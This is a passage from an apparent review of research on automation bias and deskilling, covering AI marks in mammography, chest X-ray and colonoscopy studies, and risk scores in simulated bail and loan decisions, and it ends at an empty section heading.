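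About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. These students used the labels but made no better decisions overall than the others. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its right advice, 87% compared with 91%, and took longer to decide. Across all missions, these shifts roughly cancelled out.

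Confidence information may help more when it identifies advice that is usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues discuss an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots made decisions about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. Some pilots reported doing this, so they would also have rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct.

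The value of an explanation also depends on how reliable people know the aid to be. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a similar task with an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Without the fuller explanation, people rejected more right advice from the weaker aid than from the stronger. The fuller explanation removed this difference, but people still accepted more wrong advice from the stronger aid. Gegoff and colleagues think people may have checked the stronger aid less, and so not examined the explanation closely enough to find the aid's rare errors.

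A follow-up experiment tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the information to help most when people received no recommendation and had to decide for themselves. Participants did seem to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they received one.

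## Mammogram reading with AI marks

The air traffic researchers could estimate how strongly advice affected a decision, but not where people had looked. Other groups have used eye trackers to record where radiologists look when reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. An AI tool can mark suspicious areas on these images. A mark may lead a radiologist to look longer at a cancer, but it may also draw attention away from the rest of the breast, including any cancer the tool missed.

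### How radiologists read a mammogram

A screening examination usually consists of four images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. Overlapping tissue can hide a lesion or look like one, so radiologists compare the views with each other and, if possible, with earlier mammograms. They look for dense masses, distorted tissue, dense areas in only one breast and clusters of tiny calcium deposits. They then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every examination.

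Few screened women have cancer. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that Dutch radiologists recalled 2.3% of screened women in 2024 and found cancer in 0.72%. Screening missed about one in four breast cancers. Doctors diagnosed these "interval cancers" between screening rounds, within two years of a clear result. Some were not visible on the earlier mammogram, while radiologists overlooked or misinterpreted others.

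Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. A radiologist who becomes more willing to recall women gains sensitivity and loses specificity. Researchers therefore also use AUC, which combines the results across all recall thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

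Programs that mark suspicious areas date from the 1990s. The early ones produced so many false marks that they slowed radiologists down and lost their trust, and several large studies found no improvement in cancer detection. Current AI systems learn from large sets of images. Most score each marked region from 1 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious regions, and the whole examination usually gets the highest of these scores. The breast radiologist Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. An image without marks is not necessarily healthy, because it may contain regions that scored just below the threshold for a mark.

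### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the radiologist's eyes and uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen they are looking. It records fixations, which are moments when the eyes pause to take in detail. From these, researchers can calculate how soon the radiologist first looked at a lesion and the total time they spent looking at it (dwell time). They can also measure coverage, the share of the breast that lay within a set distance of any fixation.

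These measures, like the click logs from the simulated life-support plant, cannot show what a person took in. Low coverage also does not necessarily mean careless reading. In the experiment described next, radiologists without AI covered only 11% of the breast but recalled 82% of the women with cancer.

### More time on the lesion and less on the rest

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 screening radiologists with four to 32 years of experience. Each read 150 examinations both with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the examinations were from women with breast cancer. The study measured coverage, the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a point where the radiologist's gaze rested (about 2.6 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away).

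| Average | Without AI | With AI | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | No |

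With the AI, the radiologists got better at telling examinations with cancer from those without, as measured by the AUC. They also recalled women with cancer in 785 of 900 readings, up from 735, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The AUC can show a clearer gain than this recall rate (the sensitivity) because it reflects how suspicious the radiologist found each examination, not only whether they recalled the woman.

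With the AI, the radiologists looked at lesions for longer but did not find them sooner. They could choose when to display the marks, and they tended to look over more of the breast before doing so. The marks may therefore have helped them judge lesions more than find them. The experiment does not confirm this, because the researchers found no reliable change in how often radiologists overlooked a lesion or looked at it and dismissed it.

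Although average reading times were similar, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated riskier. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low scores probably reassured radiologists and high scores prompted a second look. In ordinary screening, where most examinations are low-risk, this shift could save time overall.

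Gommers and colleagues describe the new pattern as a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI marks the right places, as it usually did in this experiment. In an editorial covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe wrote that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it and concluded that they could have trusted it more. The radiologists gained from the aid but, like many users of diagnostic aids, did not get its full benefit.

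### Cancers without a mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026; conference abstract, November 2025) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a different commercial system, which marked every region that scored 10 or more out of 100.

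The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the test set. Of the 60 cases, the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked something in 14 healthy women. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy women unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. These misses are omission errors, like those of Skitka's students. With AI, the readers also fixated slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

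Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers missed lesions because they searched less. That is possible, but the change in gaze was small, equivalent to about 13 fixations instead of 14 in a 30-second reading. That alone seems too little to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but given it less weight because it had no mark. The number of fixations per second doesn't show whether they looked at it.

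The readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy women, although it had wrongly marked something suspicious in every one of them. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared five or six of the women instead of three. The readers had already found these cases difficult on their own, and had wanted to recall most of the women.

Low scores are one possible explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had two AI marks with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the AI, and only two did so with it. A reader worried about a marked area may have been reassured by a score of 35, and a reader worried about another area may have been reassured because the AI had not marked it. If so, this reassurance spared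 some healthy women a recall but also led readers to miss cancers.

All the readers worked without the AI first, so the order of the rounds could also explain the results. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen without any influence from the AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having half the readers start with the AI. They could also look at the correctly marked cancers, because a general reluctance to recall would lower detection there too. The gaze results somewhat support an effect of the AI, since the readers' fixations changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

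Taib and colleagues suggest that makers set their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. Lowering the threshold for marks would do this, but it would also produce more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although cases with many marks may also be harder to read. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. They could then search the whole breast before seeing any marks, but they might still drop a correct suspicion after seeing that the AI had not marked it.

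### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category instead of marking a place to look. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

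| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare different mammograms, and the radiologists did not rate any of them without a suggestion. Part of the gap may therefore exist because right suggestions helped, rather than because wrong ones did harm. All three groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, so the right suggestions may have raised the less experienced radiologists' scores to match those of their senior colleagues.

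Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. The British readers, most of whom had long experience, did not seem to be misled by false marks, but their detection still fell when a mark was missing. Experience may therefore protect radiologists better against false alarms than against omissions.

A later experiment tested whether showing the evidence behind a suggestion would help. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions and a heat map of the areas they were based on. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. With the heat maps, automation bias among the least experienced readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the most experienced still made a biased decision in about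 one in six of the altered cases. The heat maps always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single lung lump. In the first session, boxes marked suspicious areas from the moment an image appeared. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the lumps and appear on 20% of the healthy images, and they told the radiologists how accurate the boxes were. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes.

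The researchers analysed gaze only on images where a box correctly marked the lump. With boxes, the radiologists first looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also took 4.9 seconds longer overall, and their gaze covered an average of about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues call this "find fast, verify thoroughly".

In mammography, by contrast, radiologists found lesions no faster and coverage fell. One possible reason for the difference is that the radiologists reading lung images saw the boxes from the start, so they could not look over the image first. Knowing that the boxes were often wrong may also have encouraged them to check the rest of the lungs. The order of the sessions could have added to the difference, because they had already seen every image once when they read without boxes, which may have made them faster.

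The three radiologists also differed widely on the 12 images where the lump had no box and there was no false box elsewhere. One radiologist found eight of the 12 lumps in the session without boxes but only two in the session with boxes. The other two improved from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist who got worse was also the fastest reader and had accepted 99% of the correct boxes. One person and 12 images are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how an average could hide a serious problem with one reader.

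Experience may also affect whether AI changes how a radiologist searches an image. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues recorded the eye movements of six trainees and six experts before, during and after they used AI. They divided each X-ray into a grid and compared the order in which people looked at the squares. The trainees' viewing became less systematic with AI and remained so afterwards, while the experts' did not change. A less systematic search is not necessarily less accurate, and colonoscopy studies give more direct evidence of how well people perform without AI after using it.

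### From a test set to a screening programme

Researchers include extra cancers and AI errors in a test set because they would otherwise need far more cases. With about ten cancers per 1,000 women, a random sample of 60 examinations would usually contain one cancer or none. Researchers can use an enriched set to measure how strongly a missing mark affects readers under test conditions, but not how often this happens in practice.

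The Dutch figures imply about ten cancers per 1,000 screened women, including those that doctors diagnose within two years of a clear result. If an AI failed to mark two of the ten, and the missing marks had the effect that Taib and colleagues found, a radiologist would find 71% of these two cancers without the AI and 39% with it, or 1.42 and 0.78 cancers. As a rough estimate, the missing marks would lead the radiologist to miss about 0.64 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more in roughly 1,600 women.

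In the British test set, 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the AI had missed. With the same drop in sensitivity, a radiologist would miss about 4.5 more cancers per 60 readings there, or 75 per 1,000, which is more than 100 times as many as in the screening example. The AI would also have marked eight of the ten cancers in the screening example. If its marks raised the radiologist's detection of those eight by eight percentage points, that would offset the 0.64 extra cancers missed.

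The two unmarked cancers are an assumption, and the drop from 71% to 39% might not carry over to practice. Radiologists who rarely see the AI miss a cancer might check less than people in an experiment, or they might check more because a real patient depends on them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats both this experiment and the one by Dratsch and colleagues as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to AI errors, not as estimates of the size of the effect in routine screening. A second radiologist may also catch a cancer the first missed, though less reliably if both saw the same image without a mark.

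The calculation for false alarms is even less certain. The mammograms of the 14 healthy women in the British test set looked so suspicious that a typical reader wanted to recall 11 of the women, whereas Dutch radiologists recall about one woman in 43. Such difficult cases must be rare in screening, so the improvement in specificity would apply to only a small share of healthy women.

### Results from screening programmes

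Screening trials can measure the net effect. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI sorted the examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and the high-risk ones received extra scrutiny. It also highlighted suspicious findings, so the trial tested the combined effect of the marks and the new reading procedure.

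Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial also counted interval cancers, which would include cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologist had noticed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

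The AI did not lead to a large overall increase in missed cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The total also doesn't show whether radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, since these could be outnumbered by cancers that radiologists noticed only because of the AI. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* lists further limits, including that the trial used a single AI system in one country with mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

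Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These studies did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

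## Colonoscopy with and after AI polyp detection

The mammography studies tracked radiologists' eyes only while they read images, with or without AI marks, so they could not show whether months of work with the marks change how someone searches without them. A lasting change might lead to deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with a tool. Chess experiments have tested for short-term after-effects of advice. Colonoscopy provides data over months and years because some clinics use AI for only some examinations.

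### Searching a moving image

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so endoscopists remove them.

AI detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is one. They also control the camera, so the software cannot mark a polyp they never bring into view, such as one behind a fold.

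The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one and a second adenoma in the same patient adds nothing. It also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described below, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the rate can fall simply because more of the patients are young.

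Trials generally find higher detection rates while the AI is on. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. In relative terms, detection was 26% higher with ENDO-AID, the system used in the Polish study, and 15% higher with GI Genius, which several of the other studies used.

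### Eyes that travel less

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 colonoscopy clips to 11 experienced people and ten novices. Each person watched the clips once with AI boxes and once without, three weeks apart, and pressed a button on seeing a polyp. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software had wrongly drawn boxes in them.

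Eye trackers gave usable data for 17 people. Their gaze travelled a median of 233 centimetres with the boxes and 249 without them, a drop of about 7%. On the clips without polyps, the distance fell from 369 to 330 centimetres, or about 11%.

The boxes did not make people faster or more accurate. The software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but participants took 2.90 seconds with its help and 2.97 without. They found 16 of the 17 polyps either way. They mistook normal lining for a polyp in six clips with the boxes and four without.

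Troya and colleagues presume that people kept their gaze in one area while waiting for a box to appear. Someone who does this could miss a polyp that the software fails to mark. A shorter gaze path does not necessarily mean a worse search, though, as *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slower eye movements to finding more adenomas. The participants in the clip experiment had no camera to steer, and nobody tested how they searched after using AI for a long time.

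### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares what endoscopists found without AI before and after they began using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, on a random schedule.

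The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
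|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 unaided examinations, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points after AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

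The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. That was too few for the study to rule out a substantial drop in their detection.

Detection rates fell in all four centres, but the drop varied widely between endoscopists. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the unaided examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop in detections. Rates also fell most in the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain the differences between centres better than it would explain the drop in all four.

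### Other explanations for the fall

The random schedule makes it unlikely that differences between patients explain the result. Endoscopists could not reserve the AI for difficult patients, so the aided and unaided patients in the second period should have been similar.

The comparison between the two periods had no such schedule, so other changes could have affected it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists who had other reasons for a colonoscopy. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 before adjustment. However, the researchers did not know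 the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of patients, and could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

Endoscopists may also have hurried through the longer lists, though the total workload may have grown by less than these figures suggest because the centres had stopped screening. The study had no record of how long each endoscopist spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped show whether they hurried. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible explanation, since the first period began in September and the second ended in March.

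The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the clinics introduced AI, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software had improved detection by 26%, as in the trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 36%. The endoscopists may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower detection both with and without AI. Data from similar clinics without AI over the same months could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

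Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that if using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, trials that compare their days with and without AI will overestimate its benefit. In Poland, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate without AI had already fallen to 22.4%.

Even if the AI had a real effect, endoscopists may not have lost an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. This might reverse quickly. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues instead propose "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to exposing the whole lining. Budzyń and colleagues' study did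 not measure motivation or attention, so it cannot support one account over the other. In their reply to the letters, they called their work hypothesis-generating.

### Unaided detection in Japan and Norway

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in detection. It followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so the endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, then tracked detection with a running total that rises when results are above the expected rate and falls when they are below it.

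In the unaided examinations, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced improved, while those who started below 25% showed no reliable change. This suggests that decline is not inevitable, but three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

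*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, discusses another result from the same centre. Endoscopists found more adenomas of at least six millimetres without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the boxes distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. But cancers are usually easier to see than tiny polyps, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for. In either case, the comparison covers only colonoscopies done with the AI on and doesn't show how well endoscopists work without it afterwards.

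*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen endoscopists in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

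| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only reliable change was that the inexperienced group improved while the AI was on. Their detection rate after the AI was turned off looks higher than at the start, but the patients were also older by then, and the adjusted odds of detection were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03).

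The experienced endoscopists are the better comparison with Poland. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. They gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The study did not count polyps under five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

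Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore fade after endoscopists stop using AI. Nobody has tested this by following the same endoscopists through both situations, and the Japanese endoscopists, who also alternated between working with and without AI, did not get worse.

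### What aided results leave open

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies on US veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities that did not. This is good evidence that making AI available helped endoscopists find more adenomas.

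A facility's overall detection rate is weak evidence of how well its endoscopists detect adenomas without AI. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which examinations used the AI. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If a facility used AI for 80% of its examinations and detection in the other 20% fell by six percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only 1.2 points, and a gain in the aided examinations could easily hide this. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the effect on skill as undetermined.

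A smaller trial in German private practices found no reliable benefit from AI. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, randomly assigned 933 patients to an examination with or without AI and analysed 914 of them. All ten examiners had more than ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.5 percentage points worse with AI to 7.7 better. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a nine-point difference, and later calculated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm the small difference they observed.

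The AI may still have changed what the German examiners found. Adenomas under six millimetres made up 73.9% of those found with AI and 61.4% of those found without. The trial's finding of no difference between the groups is not evidence for or against deskilling, because the trial did not measure the examiners' unaided detection before they began using AI.

### From a changed gaze to a lost skill

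In another letter published with van de Sande and colleagues', Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists with AI wait for its marks instead of searching systematically, and that trainees may never learn to search well. Researchers have measured some of these steps. Troya and colleagues found that eyes move less while the AI's boxes are on. There is also experimental evidence that where endoscopists look affects what they find. GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial in which an eye tracker helped 18 endoscopists direct their gaze to the outer parts of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with this guidance and 39.2% without it.

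The change in gaze found in the clip experiment may explain the lower detection in the Polish study, but this is conjecture. The clip experiment did not find lower detection, the Polish study did not record gaze, and none of these colonoscopy studies recorded whether endoscopists' eyes still travelled less on days without AI. In an experiment with chest X-rays, trainees' viewing remained less systematic after they had used AI, which suggests that such a habit can persist. However, the experts in that experiment did not change, and the Polish endoscopists were all experienced.

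Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists work with and without AI in different periods. To separate deskilling from changes in patients, a trial would also need a control group of endoscopists who have not yet received AI, working over the same months. The veterans' study had such a group, and the Polish study had randomly chosen days without AI. A trial with both features could compare unaided detection in the two groups before and after one of them received AI. Eye tracking on the unaided days would show whether endoscopists' gaze remained narrower, and removing the AI at the end would show whether any loss in detection was temporary.

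Such a trial is feasible. By a rough calculation, it would need about 1,700 unaided examinations per group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, and more to account for differences between endoscopists. Hospitals could collect some of the data in routine work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift.

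## Risk scores in simulated bail and loan decisions

An endoscopist aims to find polyps with or without AI. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has conflicting aims. Release protects the defendant's liberty and makes it easier to prepare a defence, but the defendant may commit a crime or fail to return to court. A risk score estimates the chance of such misconduct. Seeing the score might change how likely the judge thinks misconduct is, and might also lead the judge to care more about misconduct and less about liberty.

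Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an experiment with 2,140 lay participants in the United States. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans meant for people on low incomes who cannot get an affordable bank loan.

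### Predicting a risk and weighing it

Green and Chen divide a bail or loan decision into two stages. A person first predicts the risk from the facts about a defendant or applicant, then weighs this perceived risk against other aims, such as liberty or help for poor applicants. A prediction can be more or less accurate, but the weighing has no single correct answer.

Suppose an official approves a loan when its benefit, B, is greater than p × L, where p is the perceived risk of default and L is how bad a default would be. The official then rejects every applicant whose perceived risk is above B/L. If B is 40 and L is 100, the limit is 40%. A risk score may change p, which can move an applicant across the limit, or it may make a default seem worse, which raises L and lowers the limit.

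Two officials who both perceive a 30% risk can therefore decide differently. The first has seen no score, applies the 40% limit and approves the loan. The second has seen a score and treats a default as a loss of 150 instead of 100, which lowers the limit to about 27%, and so rejects the same applicant.

Combining the two stages gives four possible scenarios:

| | Weight on risk stays the same | Weight on risk changes |
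|---|---|---|
| **Risk estimates stay the same** | The baseline, with no score | Unlikely, because earlier experiments found that scores change estimates |
| **Risk estimates change** | What supporters of risk scores usually assume | What Green and Chen expected |

### Comparing decisions at the same perceived risk

If people detain more defendants after seeing a score, they may have raised their risk estimates or become less willing to accept the same risk. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how high people think the risk is. However, asking people to estimate a risk just before they decide could make them think more about risk even without a score. Green and Chen therefore had different people make the predictions and the decisions.

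One risk score was built from the records of 47,141 felony defendants and another from 45,218 home-improvement loans. Each gave a risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, without recommending a decision. Participants read short profiles drawn from a set of 300 defendants or 300 loan applicants, and half of the participants also saw the scores. Three-quarters of the participants each made decisions about 30 people, while the rest each predicted the risk for 40.

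For each profile, Green and Chen averaged about 18 predictions from people who had seen the score and about 18 from people who had not. They treated these averages as the risk perceived by people making decisions under the same condition. They could then compare decisions made with and without a score at the same perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
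|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

These percentages come from a statistical model fitted to the decisions. In the bail setting, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. Each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. People who saw the score were less likely to detain defendants whose perceived risk was below about 42% and more likely to detain those above it.

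In the loan setting, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk. Participants who had seen a score were more than twice as likely as those who had not to reject an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%.

### Effects on detention and loans

The loan score reduced participants' overestimates of default risk. Participants without the score put the average risk at 38.5%, and those with it at 24.3%, while 15.3% of the borrowers in the sample had defaulted. Approvals did not rise, although lower risk estimates should have led to more of them. Participants without the score rejected 22.1% of applicants and those with it rejected 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

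Green and Chen used simulations of more than 4,000 other applicants to estimate how much the added caution reduced lending. The rejection rate would have been 14.9% if the score had changed only the risk estimates, but it was 23.2% with the change in caution as well. They report this difference of 8.3 percentage points as an 8.3% reduction in aid, though the government would have granted about 10% fewer loans.

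The reported 1.9% increase in racial disparity is also in percentage points. In the bail simulations, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 points if the score changed only the risk estimates, and 7.5 points, about a third larger, if it also changed the weight on risk. But the change in weight lowered detention for both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. People may judge this result differently depending on whether they care more about reducing detention or about equal treatment.

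Participants did not seem to notice the shift. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among four aims a loan official might have. Those who had seen the score gave an average of 39 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, compared with 41 among those who had not. People who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

### Did the weight on risk really change?

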